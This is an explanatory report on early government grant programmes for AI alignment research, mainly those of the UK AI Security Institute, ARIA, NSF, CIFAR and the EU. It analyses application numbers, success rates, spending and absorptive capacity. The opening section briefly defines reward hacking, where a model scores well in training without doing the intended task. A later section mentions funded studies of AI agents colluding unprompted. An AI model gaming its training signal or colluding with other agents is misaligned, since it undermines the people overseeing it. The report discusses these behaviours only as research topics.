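# Early government grant programmes for AI alignment and safety research: applications, awards and spending

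## What are these grant programmes, and what is absorptive capacity?

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend and stay under human oversight. Developers train today's systems on data rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, so a system can pick up habits that its developers neither wanted nor noticed. For example, a model may learn to get a high score in training without doing the intended task, which researchers call reward hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, AISI asked researchers how to design systems that do not attempt dangerous actions, and how to prevent such actions when a system does attempt them. Work on the second question is often called AI control.

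Since 2023 several governments have invited researchers outside their own institutes to apply for funding for AI alignment and safety research or closely related work. One motive was to speed up progress. When the British government announced a £15m alignment fund in July 2025, AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, said progress was "not happening fast enough relative to the rapid pace of AI development", as Transformer reported in *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The government also described alignment as one of the largest barriers to AI adoption, so it had an economic motive as well as a safety one. There was also little other funding. By Transformer's count, Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, funded around $12m of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024.

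Governments also wanted more people in the field. AISI's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024) states the goal of a community of researchers, which AISI wanted to start building before developers released more advanced models. *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025) reports that the directors of Canada's programme had the same aim. AISI has over 100 technical staff, but it told applicants that the problem needed people from many fields who might never have thought about it. Grants let an institute pay for some of an economist's time when it could hardly hire an economics department.

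### The calls

A call is a public invitation to apply for grants, with a stated scope, budget and deadline. In the earliest call in this report, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), the US National Science Foundation (NSF) asked for ways to guarantee the safety of systems with machine-learned parts. Open Philanthropy gave NSF $5m towards the programme.

In Britain, two public bodies run calls. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs speculative research, has a £59m programme that aims at mathematical guarantees of safety. The programme's first call was for theory (ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, 2024). Later calls covered software and interfaces (ARIA, 2025) and, in 2026, cybersecurity (Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI*). AISI has run three funds. AISI's *Grants* describes the first two, the Systemic AI Safety Grants and the Challenge Fund, which had a budget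 of £5m (SC Media UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*). The third and largest is the Alignment Project.

Canada's federal government funds a C$27m research programme at CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) describes its first grants, and *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (CIFAR, 2025) sets out a second call. The European Union's programme is the newest, and *EU Frontier AI Initiative* (Ideal-ist) gives its dates and budget.

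| Funder and call | Launch | Announced budget | Grant size |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | 27 February 2023 | $20m over two years | up to $800,000, or $800,001 to $1.5m |
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI: theory | 11 April 2024 | up to £3.5m for the first year | 10 to 16 awards planned |
| AISI, Systemic AI Safety Grants | 22 May 2024 (first notice) | no total in the first notice | around 20 exploratory grants planned |
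| ARIA, Safeguarded AI: software and interfaces | early 2025 | £14.2m | 3 to 6 teams planned |
| AISI, Challenge Fund | 5 March 2025 | £5m | £50,000 to £200,000 |
| CIFAR, Catalyst Grants | first half of 2025 | part of the C$27m | C$100,000 for one year |
| AISI, Alignment Project | 30 July 2025 | £15m | £50,000 to £1m |
| CIFAR, sociotechnical Catalyst Projects | October 2025 | part of the C$27m | up to C$70,000 a year for two years |
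| ARIA, Safeguarded AI: cybersecurity | 18 May 2026 | part of the £59m | £2m to £3.5m per team |
| European Union, Frontier AI Initiative | 17 November 2026 | €44m | one grant of €44m |

The total of the budget column overstates public money for alignment, because only the Alignment Project is devoted entirely to alignment and control. The Systemic AI Safety Grants concern the resilience of society, for example of hospitals and financial markets that come to depend on AI, and the Challenge Fund covers cyber-attacks and misuse. Canada's programme began with known and emerging risks and left aside the longer-term question of human survival. The European call fits least well. Its official text, CORDIS's *EU Frontier AI Initiative*, lists misalignment and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) among possible research areas, but the same €44m must also pay for training a frontier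 model, one at the leading edge of what AI can do.

The Alignment Project is a coalition of governments, companies and charities, so some of its funding is private. Canada, through CIFAR, contributed up to C$1m for Canadian research, and the AI company OpenAI later added £5.6m.

### From call to payment

The Alignment Project's planned timetable is a good guide to how such a grant works, because AISI published a date for nearly every step. The fund opened on 30 July 2025 and closed to applicants on 10 September. By then, a researcher had to confirm that the host organisation was eligible and submit an expression of interest, a short first-stage application that the funder uses to decide who may submit a full proposal. It consisted of up to 500 words on the problem and how to solve it, up to 500 on deliverables and timing, up to 200 on the budget, and a list of five earlier pieces of work.

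AISI gave itself one week to read the initial applications. It judged each on whether it was relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and on whether the team could deliver. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks, until 15 October, to write a full proposal with a detailed budget. AISI assigned each of them a "research sponsor" to help improve the proposal. A panel independent of the sponsors made the final assessment, and every funder in the coalition could also score proposals by its own criteria. AISI planned to announce decisions between 5 and 19 November. Winners had two weeks to sign a funding agreement, and work was to begin within two weeks of signing.

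Unlike AISI, NSF had no first stage and asked every applicant for a full proposal, with a project description of up to 15 pages. An application to NSF therefore took much more work than an expression of interest to AISI, so comparing the two counts would overstate demand for the British fund relative to NSF's programme.

Payment is the last stage of a grant, and it is slow. AISI reimburses grantees monthly in arrears, after they have done the work, spent the money and reported on agreed milestones. In exceptional cases it will consider paying in advance. A grant programme therefore has three different totals, which people often confuse. The announced sum is what a government says it will make available, the awarded sum is what it promises to named projects, and the paid sum is what it has paid out.

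Suppose a ministry announces a £10m fund in spring. In December it signs agreements with twenty projects for £400,000 each, or £8m in all. Every project starts on 1 January, runs for two years and spends evenly, so together they spend about £333,000 a month. The ministry pays each month's bill a month later, so when its financial year ends on 31 March it has paid only for January and February. It can then correctly report £10m announced, £8m awarded and about £667,000 spent, with every project on schedule.

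Real programmes show similar gaps. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that in 2025 CIFAR awarded C$2.4m of Canada's C$27m. Funders can also cancel funding they have announced. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page still includes a promise of £18m to a single non-profit body for machine-learning work, next to a notice that ARIA has cancelled that part of the programme in a "strategic pivot". Sometimes a funder's own description of a figure changes. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* gives £27m as the total funding available to the Alignment Project after new partners joined, while a later AISI page, *The Alignment Project*, gives over £27m as the amount awarded.

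### Absorptive capacity

Economists use the term "absorptive capacity" for the amount of extra money a field can spend in a given period before the value of the added work falls below an acceptable level. UIA's *Limited country capacity to absorb foreign aid* defines a country's absorptive capacity similarly, as the resources it can invest while still earning more than a socially acceptable rate of return.

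Let *v*(*M*) be the value of the work that the last pound buys when a field spends *M* extra pounds in a year, and let *v*\* be the lowest value a funder will accept. If *v* falls as *M* rises, absorptive capacity is the *M* at which *v*(*M*) = *v*\*. Two funders who agree on every fact about a field can therefore disagree about its capacity, because one of them sets *v*\* higher. Capacity also depends on the period, since a sum too large for a field to use well in one year might be useful over five. It depends on the quality of the marginal project, which is the last one funded or the first one turned down when reviewers rank proposals by quality, so the average quality of the work a funder has already paid for is not enough to determine it.

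Students of business know the phrase from *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990), where it has a different meaning. There it refers to a firm's ability to recognise useful outside knowledge, take it in and make money from it. Cohen and Levinthal argued that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows, so it builds up over time. A firm that fails to invest early may be shut out of an area later.

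But the phrase was already four decades old in development aid, where it was about money. Guillaumont and Guillaumont Jeanneney (2007), in *Absorptive Capacity*, traced it to a 1949 World Bank report. In 1957 Max Millikan and Walt Rostow proposed sharing out aid according to each country's absorptive capacity, and in 1961 Paul Rosenstein-Rodan used the concept to work out how much capital poor countries needed. They wanted more aid and used the concept to argue for it. Half a century later, people used it mainly to warn about waste. Guillaumont and Guillaumont Jeanneney thought the concern about effectiveness was real but could also be a pretext for giving less.

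They found four meanings in use, two of which carry over to research grants. The first is slow disbursement, where a donor commits money and the recipient takes years to draw it down. The other is falling returns, which they called the more classical sense. *Absorptive Capacity*, a dictionary entry by Eckaus (2018), defines the concept in this second sense, in which the faster the investment, the less productive each new piece of it. Evidence of one is easily mistaken for evidence of the other. *Aid absorption*, a review by Haider (2018) for the British aid ministry, describes the crudest measure of absorptive capacity as the money a recipient spent in a year divided by the money donors offered. For the invented ministry above, that figure is under 7 per cent, even though its twenty projects are on schedule, because of the starting date and payment in arrears. Haider also reported cases in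 which the donors' own procedures caused the problem because recipients had not learned to use them. A research fund may likewise spend slowly because its paperwork holds up good researchers.

Absorptive capacity also depends on the time frame. In the short run, the limit is the number of people who can already do the work and have time for it. In the long run, it includes people whom a funder could train or draw in from other fields, so the funding itself changes the limit. *Big Push versus Absorptive Capacity* (Guillaumont and Guillaumont Jeanneney, 2007) concludes that the amount of aid a country can absorb depends heavily on how much it gets and in what form. Cohen and Levinthal's point about firms supports the same conclusion. Several of the calls are openly based on this expectation. ARIA offered to pay for tutorials and teaching videos so that more engineers could follow the mathematics,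 and Canada's first grants pay for postdoctoral researchers. A grant to a newcomer may produce weak work this year but a competent alignment researcher in three years, so a funder who counts only the work will consider it a poor return.

### Two readings of a crowded call

AISI received over 800 applications for the Alignment Project and funded 60. A programme's success rate is the number of funded projects divided by the number of applications. Oversubscription is the amount by which requests exceed what the call can fund, measured in applications or in money. If 100 teams ask for £400,000 each and the budget is £4m, the call is oversubscribed by 90 applications, or £36m.

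One possible explanation for so many applicants is that the field is short of money, and researchers are ready to do good work that nobody is paying them to do. This is roughly the official view. Irving called alignment "under-resourced" in remarks carried by the technology news site DIGIT at the launch, and AISI later wrote that the scale and breadth of the applications made it optimistic about what the field could achieve with sustained support.

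The rival reading is that the field is short of good projects and the call drew many weak ones. The first stage required about 1,200 words from each applicant. AISI welcomed people who were only beginning to explore the subject, and encouraged those unsure whether their idea was in scope to apply anyway. A fund that offers up to £1m on those terms will attract many researchers whose work is only loosely connected with alignment, and the number of such applicants doesn't show how much more money the field could use well.

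The readings differ over the quality of the proposals just below the funding line. Two calls could each receive 100 applications and have money for ten, giving both a success rate of 10 per cent. In one, the proposals that reviewers ranked 11th to 40th are nearly as good as the 10th, so four times the budget would have funded nearly four times as much good work. In the other, the 11th is much worse than the 10th, so a larger budget would have gone to projects that the reviewers did not want.

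## What did AISI's two smaller calls draw, and what did they fund?

AISI's first call, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, drew over 300 applications. Outside reviewers shortlisted about four times as many projects as AISI funded, so the call gives some idea of what narrowly missed funding, although few of the winning projects were about alignment. The Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, was more closely related to alignment, but far less is known about who applied and who won.

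### Systemic safety and model safety

On 22 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, offered researchers up to £8.5m to study how society could protect itself from AI risks, a subject AISI called systemic AI safety. *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, AISI's set of answers for applicants, defined it as protecting societies and their key infrastructure from the risks of deploying AI, and contrasted it with model safety, which means making the models themselves safer. Alignment is part of model safety.

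Faked images can be fought by changing the AI models that generate them or by intervening on the platforms that spread them. In the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*, Donelan's department gave the second approach as an example of what it wanted to fund. AISI made the same distinction for cyber-attacks in its introduction to the programme. Its own testers measure how much a model can help an attacker, whereas a systemic project would examine how vulnerable critical infrastructure is to such attacks and how to protect it, perhaps by using AI.

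Systemic safety is wider than alignment, because many of its problems would remain even if every model did exactly what its user intended. One project AISI funded studied models that can work out where someone took a photograph. Such a model can be dangerous even when it obeys its user, depending on why the user wants the location. *Nowhere to Hide?*, a Privacy International report from the project, also considers social media companies that might make money from the locations.

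AISI deliberately kept the scope broad. It asked about risks over the next two to five years to the economy, national infrastructure and sectors such as education, the media, law and health. A telecoms engineer and a professor of employment relations could both apply, so the number of applications may partly reflect that breadth.

### From announcement to call

Researchers had to wait nearly five months before they could apply. Labour came to power in the meantime, and the new government gave more detail on the aims and timetable of its predecessor's scheme, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. It kept the £8.5m total but split it into phases. The first, worth £4m, opened on 15 October 2024 for around 20 projects of up to £200,000 each. The rest would come "in due course as further phases are launched", in the words of the UK government's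 *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*.

The first-phase awards were seed grants, meant to pay for 12 months of exploratory work or a proof of concept. Applicants had six weeks to apply, until 26 November. The project lead had to work for an eligible university, business, charity or public body in Britain. Foreign researchers could join as co-leads, and up to 30 per cent of a grant could go abroad. Nobody could lead more than one application, though a lead could co-lead one other, so the number of applications is close to the number of separate teams.

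AISI asked for only an approximate budget at this stage, and only shortlisted teams had to provide a detailed one. That made applying less work and probably increased the number of applicants.

### How AISI chose 20 projects

Two public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and Innovate UK, ran the review, and AISI kept the final decision. AISI set a tight timetable in the official listing, *Systemic Safety Grants*. It promised the results of the first sift by mid-December, about three weeks after the deadline. A panel would meet in early January, and the winners were to start work on 5 February 2025, 16 weeks after the call opened.

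AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* reports that more than 150 external reviewers read the applications and shortlisted 82. An expert panel chaired by Siân John, chief technology officer of the security company NCC Group, then judged those on merit and potential impact. AISI picked 20 based on the panel's assessments.

| Stage | Projects | Share of previous stage | Share of all applications |
|---|---|---|---|
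| Applications | over 300 | | |
| Shortlisted by reviewers | 82 | about 27% | about 27% |
| Funded by AISI | 20 | about 24% | under 7% |

The success rate of under 7 per cent reflects how many people applied, not the quality of their applications, because AISI had settled on around 20 grants in May 2024, before anyone had applied. With 100 applications the rate would have been 20 per cent, and with 1,000 it would have been 2 per cent.

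Of the 82 shortlisted projects, 62 got nothing. Funding all 82 at the maximum would have cost £16.4m, about four times the first phase's budget. The £4.5m that the government was holding back for later phases would have funded 22 of the 62 at the maximum. If most of the 62 were nearly as good as the winners, systemic safety researchers could have made good use of at least twice as much money as AISI gave them that winter.

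It is hard to tell whether they were that good, because AISI released no scores with the results. A funder with 20 places may well shortlist about four candidates for each simply because that is a sensible number for a panel to discuss. AISI also didn't choose on merit alone. It had told applicants that it would select in line with the programme's objectives as well as the panel's recommendations, so it might have passed over a strong proposal on hospitals because it already had one.

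AISI had also warned that it might use partial randomisation to draw up the shortlist. Funders who do this usually accept the applications with the best reviews, reject those with the worst, and draw lots among the rest, on the grounds that reviewers can't reliably rank them. AISI did not mention a lottery when it announced the winners. If it held one, some applications that missed the shortlist had reviews as good as some of the 82 shortlisted, and there were more than 62 near misses.

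The total amount that applicants requested is also unclear. If 300 teams had each asked for the £200,000 maximum, the total would have been £60m, or 15 times the first phase's budget. This upper limit includes requests that reviewers rejected at the first stage.

### What the 20 projects studied

Most of the money went to universities, which are the first-named organisation on 17 of the 20 projects. The other three belong to the Alan Turing Institute, the health technology company Newtons Tree and the research centre of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. Oxford leads three projects, and Edinburgh and King's College London lead two each. Two projects have partners overseas, one in Canada and one in Australia. The May announcement listed the Turing Institute as a delivery partner for the programme, but by October AISI named only EPSRC and Innovate UK in that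 role.

The projects' subjects have little in common beyond AI. The Turing Institute's team studied AI-made disinformation during security incidents and how to keep it from causing public disorder. Newtons Tree worked on the oversight of language models in clinics, and a group at Ulster University studied the use of AI agents in judicial decisions. (An agent is a system that takes actions by itself, such as sending emails or booking travel.) Gina Neff at Queen Mary University of London looked at what workers need in order to counter AI risks in the workplace. Other teams studied investment advice, wearable devices, self-driving cars and the confidentiality of data people send to AI models.

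Judging by titles and AISI's descriptions, only one of the 20, *AI and Hard Choices* by Nick Hawes and Ruth Chang at Oxford, is clearly about alignment. It fits AISI's description of work on decision theory that would lead AI systems to make "safer and more aligned choices". Chang is a philosopher known for the idea that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not equally good. A program that gives every option a score cannot represent this, because two scores are either equal or one is higher.

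Three more projects are borderline alignment research. One at Edinburgh and one at King's College London study how AI agents compete and cooperate. AISI wanted such work to show how collusion might emerge without anyone designing it, and a system that colludes when nobody intended it to is fairly clearly misaligned. The third, at Oxford, studies agents that operate a computer. Adel Bibi, one of its leaders, said in the Oxford Robotics Institute's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience* that the team would look for risks and points of attack and work towards certifying and defending the agents. This is at least as much security research as alignment research.

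On a strict count, one of the 20 projects bears on alignment, and it can have received at most £200,000; on a generous count, four do, with at most £800,000 between them. If the same proportions held among all 300 applicants, between 15 and 60 of them would have proposed alignment work. This is a rough guess, because AISI chose a varied set of winners and may have favoured unusual subjects, but it shows how little of the demand in this call could have been for alignment funding.

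### The second phase

AISI designed the seed grants as the first of two phases. When the programme was announced, the government said the most promising proposals would become longer-term projects and might receive further funding, and AISI said it would invite bids for "more substantial proposals". In October, AISI told applicants that the results of the first phase would help it decide what to fund in the second. One of its main criteria for the first phase's success was whether the projects identified promising directions for larger grants.

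No official record of a second call has been found. When AISI announced the 20 winners, it described what they would do over the next 12 months and did not mention larger grants later. In 2025 AISI's grants page listed the application window as closed and the 20 projects as under way, and gave no date for another window. The overview of DSIT's annual report (2026) covers AISI's model tests, its staff numbers and its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but does not mention grants. This omission is weak evidence, since a summary of a whole department's year could easily leave out a scheme of this size.

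The one claim to the contrary is in a September 2025 update to Werner's *UK Government Launches £8.5 Million Grants Program to Boost AI Safety Research* (2024), on the website of an AI auditing company. It reports that DSIT confirmed a second phase of £4m to £4.5m in July 2025, with a call in October and decisions in early 2026. No official notice supports this. The update's account of the first phase is also doubtful, because it describes projects on election deepfakes and on AI in the energy sector, and neither subject appears in the 20 titles AISI published.

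The timetable may have been part of the problem. Startup Networks, a business website that copied the government's listing, gives 31 March 2026 as the closing date of the whole £8.5m scheme. AISI wanted to draw on the seed projects' results before it gave out larger grants, but those projects were due to start in February 2025 and run for 12 months. If the closing date is right, they would have finished a few weeks before the scheme closed, leaving almost no time for a second phase.

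The twenty seed grants were worth at most £200,000 each, or £4m in total, so at least £4.5m of the announced £8.5m did not go to the seed projects. There is no public account of what happened to the rest. Ministers may have cancelled it or moved it to other work, or the department may never have set it aside, since the original promise was only of "up to" £8.5m. The Challenge Fund may have replaced the second phase, though nobody in government appears to have said so. It opened within weeks of when the seed projects were due to start, had a similar amount to give and included societal resilience among its subjects. It also had the same limit of £200,000 per project, so a seed project that was ready to grow could not have obtained a larger grant there.

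AISI never invited the second round of bids that would have tested whether it had run out of good proposals, so none of this suggests that it had. If AISI had offered the 20 teams larger grants after a year, the number ready to use them well would have been direct evidence of how quickly a new field can grow on public money.

### The Challenge Fund

The Challenge Fund had £5m to give in grants of £50,000 to £200,000, enough for 25 to 100 projects. *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, the UK government's launch announcement of 5 March 2025, invited applications from researchers and non-profit organisations anywhere in the world, with no need for a British lead. Businesses were not eligible, although they could apply for the systemic grants.

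Business Wales' *Challenge Fund* lists the fund's four areas as safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience. Two of the four count as alignment research in this report's sense. When the fund opened, AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, singled out alignment and human oversight as key open questions. AISI gave priority to research that would not happen without the grant. This matters for absorptive capacity because a grant for work that a university would have paid for anyway spends public money without adding research.

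Unlike the systemic call, the fund accepted expressions of interest at any time, and AISI gave itself up to 12 weeks to answer each one. Shortlisted teams then spent about four to six weeks writing a full application with a research sponsor from AISI, an arrangement the Alignment Project later adopted. AISI allowed itself another 12 weeks for the final decision. The process could take 28 to 30 weeks, so a team that applied on the first day might have waited until about the end of September. Yet the government had said publicly in March that it would announce successful projects within 12 weeks, or by 28 May.

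The sponsors also limited how many proposals the fund could handle, because each shortlisted team needed weeks of attention from a researcher who had other work at AISI. Even when it has money and good proposals, a fund like this can turn applicants away or keep them waiting because its staff are busy.

AISI's *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund*, published in June 2025, reported over a hundred applications in the first three months. It named no winners, although the promised 12 weeks had passed. Would-be applicants had asked for the programme to be clearer, faster and more accessible. Budgeting had often caused confusion, so AISI issued guidance on costs. It also updated its research priorities, arranged a second webinar and dropped its rule of paying only at the end of a project, which had been hard on small organisations. The paperwork and payment terms may therefore have deterred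 some researchers, much as Haider found that donors' own procedures delayed the spending of aid.

The Challenge Fund's hundred applications in three months are only roughly comparable with the systemic call's 300 in six weeks. The Challenge Fund was open to the whole world, but the systemic call covered far more subjects and admitted businesses. Many researchers write applications only when a deadline forces them to, and a rolling fund like the Challenge Fund has no deadline until it is about to close. The figure of a hundred also leaves out everyone who applied in June and July, including teams that took up AISI's invitation to "re-apply".

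The fund closed on 1 August 2025, according to both of its notices on the government's contracts register, Contracts Finder (2025). This seems to have been earlier than planned, because Intelapp's *AISI Challenge Fund Grant*, a copy of the notice on a tender website that appears to date from August 2025, still listed a deadline about seven months away. There is no public explanation for the closure. AISI may have closed the fund because it had opened the much larger Alignment Project on 30 July, which would have given anyone with an alignment proposal good reason to apply there instead. It could equally have committed the £5m already, or run short of staff to review proposals.

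There is also no known public figure for the final number of applications, the number of awards or the amount awarded, and no list of grantees like the one for the systemic grants. Parliamentary answers do not seem to provide this information. Contracts Finder lists no awards under either notice and marks both as closed, which can mean either that a department is still considering applicants or that it found none suitable. The amount awarded would be especially useful to know. In a rolling fund, reviewers can hold each proposal to a standard as it arrives instead of filling a set number of places. If AISI worked that way and still had money left when it closed the fund, good proposals may have been scarce, whereas if the £5m ran out in five months, the fund was probably too small.

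## How did the Alignment Project turn over 800 applications into 60 grants?

In the Alignment Project, AISI's researchers cut more than 800 short applications to 101 and helped those teams write full proposals. A separate panel then assessed the proposals. By the time AISI announced 60 grants in February 2026, the fund had grown from £15m to £27m. Three months before that announcement, AISI's chief scientist had said publicly that it had more promising proposals than it could pay for, so the call partly tests whether there are enough good projects to use extra money.

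### What the fund offered

AISI had nine partners at the launch, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Four were public bodies or ran largely on public money: the Canadian AI Safety Institute, CIFAR, ARIA and UK Research and Innovation, the parent body of EPSRC. Two were companies, the AI developer Anthropic and the cloud computing provider Amazon Web Services (AWS). The others were Schmidt Sciences, a non-profit that Eric and Wendy Schmidt founded in 2024, and two private funders, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund. The government did not break the £15m down by partner, so the taxpayers' share is unclear.

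The partners also described the total differently. The British announcement gave a minimum, "over £15 million", while Schmidt Sciences (2025) gave a maximum, writing that the coalition planned to direct "up to $20 million" to research. The two figures were about equal at the exchange rate of the time.

The total is even less certain because sources seem to differ on whether it includes computing credits. AWS offered up to £5m in credits for its cloud services, so that university researchers could run experiments too large for their own machines. *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (Davidson, 2025) listed these credits as an addition to the £15m, but Transformer described a single £15m effort that would provide grants, computing and venture capital. If the credits were part of the total, as little as £10m may have been left for salaries and other costs.

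The fund was open to many kinds of research within its two questions, on alignment and control. AISI had no preference between theory and experiment, and it would consider non-technical work and topics outside its list of priorities. It would fund research into new threats as well as defences.

Grants ran from £50,000 to £1m, and the partners were willing to consider larger ones. At those sizes £15m could fund 15 to 300 projects, and AISI did not fix a number in advance. The ELLIS Institute (2026), a German research centre with one of the larger teams, reported that its award would pay five researchers to work full time for two years.

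Companies could also apply, but whereas universities and non-profits received grants, a company might receive an investment from one of the private partners in return for a share of the business. *Alex HT's Shortform*, a set of posts on the forum LessWrong, gave a range for these investments from $100,000 for a start-up raising its first money to $1m or $2m for others. British subsidy law was one reason for the different terms, because a business that had already received more than £315,000 in certain public grants over three years might not be eligible for another.

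Every winner could also get advice from an AISI researcher during the project. This may have helped a physicist or economist new to alignment as much as the computing credits did, since much of the difficulty is knowing which problems matter and what others have tried.

### From a short form to a decision

The first form, the expression of interest, was easy to complete, and applicants could revise its budget later. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) also let researchers submit the form before their institutions had given all necessary approvals. University finance offices can take weeks to cost a project, so this probably brought in applicants who would otherwise have missed the six-week window.

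The Alignment Project set no limit on applications from one institution, and one person could submit several if they described different projects. The 800 applications may therefore have come from fewer than 800 teams.

AISI first checked that each applicant was eligible by reviewing their legal registration and finances and screening for signs of fraud. It then sent eligible applicants' forms to its research sponsors, the researchers who would later help shortlisted teams.

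A proposal had to meet all five of the sponsors' criteria. To be relevant, it needed a well-defined problem and an explanation of how the work would serve the fund's aims. To be feasible, it needed a plan that could succeed with the time and money requested. It also had to be innovative, going beyond small improvements to existing methods, and actionable, producing something definite and getting it to people who could use it. The fifth criterion covered the team's skills and record, and whether its budget was reasonable.

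In principle, then, a famous team could not make up for an unoriginal idea. But reviewers probably had some room for judgement, because AISI also told applicants after a webinar that it would evaluate the forms "holistically".

Pass marks of this kind set an absolute standard, so the number of proposals that meet it does not depend on the budget. But AISI added a second test when it drew up the shortlist. It had no quota, and chose proposals by their "likelihood of funding success", which depends partly on how much money is available. Some proposals may have met all five criteria and still missed the shortlist because AISI doubted that it could fund them, so the number that were good enough may have been higher than 101.

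AISI also planned only one week for the sponsors to read the applications, which totalled nearly a million words if every applicant used the full allowance. The sponsors probably rejected some strong applications and advanced some weak ones. About 700 rejected applicants received no individual feedback, so they never learned whether they had come close. AISI invited them to revise their ideas for a later round, but it later dropped its plan for one in 2026.

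Each shortlisted team then worked with a sponsor on its full proposal. The sponsor could help narrow the question, criticise the method, point out risks and match the budget to the work. According to AISI, the teams also sharpened their "theory of change", their account of how the research would make AI safer.

The sponsors did not sit on the final panel, because AISI wanted to avoid "advocacy bias", the temptation to favour a proposal one has helped to write. The panel made recommendations and a selection board made the decisions. The sponsors still had a large influence on the result, because they had chosen the 101 proposals and then helped to improve them. Those weeks of help may have made some weak ideas fundable. The number of good proposals therefore depended partly on how much time AISI's researchers could spare, as it had in the Challenge Fund.

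Partners could also apply their own criteria, and some had particular interests. At the launch, Nora Ammann of ARIA said ARIA was especially interested in mathematically rigorous assurances about advanced systems, which would complement its Safeguarded AI programme. A proposal's chances therefore depended on its overall quality and on whether it suited one of the partners.

The fund had an advisory board of seven researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, Shafi Goldwasser and Zico Kolter. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the 60 grants, and Kolter sits on the board of OpenAI, which later gave money to the fund. AISI described the advisers' job as guiding the research focus and did not list choosing projects among their duties. It also told applicants that it would take conflicts of interest into account from the first quality review onwards.

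### Newcomers and earlier applicants

AISI welcomed newcomers to alignment but was less open to people who had never done research. When someone asked whether career changers could apply, it answered that evidence of having delivered work in the field was important and that applications without it were less likely to be approved. AISI also expected teams to have the necessary skills already, so grants could pay PhD students and postdoctoral researchers who worked on a project but could not pay for training.

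PhD students could not lead a project unless their university employed them. Teams of one or two people were welcome, and AISI offered to find host organisations for independent researchers who needed someone to manage the grant.

AISI seems to have most wanted newcomers who were established researchers in other subjects. The winners included economists at Yale and MIT. Recruiting such people increases a field's capacity faster than training beginners does, because a professor of economics already knows how to run a project and may have students who can join it. The main uncertainty is whether their methods will help with alignment, and some of these projects may be good economics with little bearing on AI safety.

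AISI also encouraged people it had turned down for the Systemic AI Safety Grants or the Challenge Fund to apply again. Its three calls drew more than 1,200 applications in total, but an unknown number came from the same researchers with similar ideas, so that total overstates how many people wanted to do this work.

### The numbers at each stage

The applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, or about 1.7 per institution.

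| | Systemic AI Safety Grants | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | over 300 | over 800 |
| Shortlisted | 82 | 101 |
| Funded | 20 | 60 |
| Share of applications shortlisted | about 27% | about 13% |
| Share of shortlist funded | about 24% | about 59% |
| Share of applications funded | under 7% | at most 7.5% |
| Who drew up the shortlist | outside reviewers | AISI's research sponsors |

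The Alignment Project and the systemic call funded almost the same share of applicants, but the Alignment Project rejected a larger share at the first stage. Only about one in eight of its applicants got past the first form, but more than half of the shortlisted teams then won grants. The systemic call rejected a slightly larger share at its second stage than at its first.

Part of the explanation is that each team shortlisted for the Alignment Project needed weeks of a sponsor's attention, so AISI had good reason to shortlist only proposals it expected to fund.

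The new money probably made a bigger difference. If projects cost the same on average whichever donor paid for them, the original £15m would have covered 33 of the 60. The panel would then have funded about 33 per cent of the shortlist instead of 59 per cent, and its rate would have been much closer to the systemic call's 24 per cent. The overall success rate would have been about 4 per cent.

The winners also came from fewer countries than the applicants. The 60 projects come from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, so at least 34 of the 42 applicant countries won nothing. Chance could account for much of this. If every application had the same 7.5 per cent chance, a country that sent five would still have about a two-in-three chance of winning nothing. AISI did not publish the number of applications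 from each country, so there is no good way to tell whether the selection favoured some countries.

### How £15m became £27m

From the first day, the government had invited more funders to join. On 27 November 2025, after the deadline for full proposals, Irving (2025) asked on Bluesky whether anyone wanted to fund alignment research. Irving wrote that AISI had reviewed more than 800 applications and found about 100 of them "very promising", which left a funding gap of £13m to £17m.

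The hundred or so promising applications were almost certainly the 101 on the shortlist. Irving's post was an appeal for money, so it was likely to present the proposals favourably. But Irving and colleagues had read the proposals and rejected about seven in eight applications before making the appeal.

In February 2026 AISI announced another £12m and six new partners: OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy. OpenAI gave $7.5m (about £5.6m), nearly half of the new money and about a fifth of the enlarged fund. AISI did not say how much each of the others gave. The Australian institute was the only government body among the six, so private donors probably supplied most of the increase.

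Governments set up the fund, paid the staff who ran it and supplied some of its first £15m. But when there were more good proposals than the budget could cover, a company that builds AI systems provided the largest known share of the extra money. The fund's growth is therefore evidence of how much money alignment researchers could use, but much weaker evidence of how much the British government was willing to spend.

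OpenAI argued in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that outside researchers could explore theories and unusual ideas that a large AI developer might neglect, and that this work would matter especially if today's methods stop working on future systems. Giving through AISI was also practical, it said, because AISI already had a selection process under way and a large pool of expert-reviewed proposals. OpenAI did not have to set up its own programme, and Renaissance Philanthropy helped to administer the grant.

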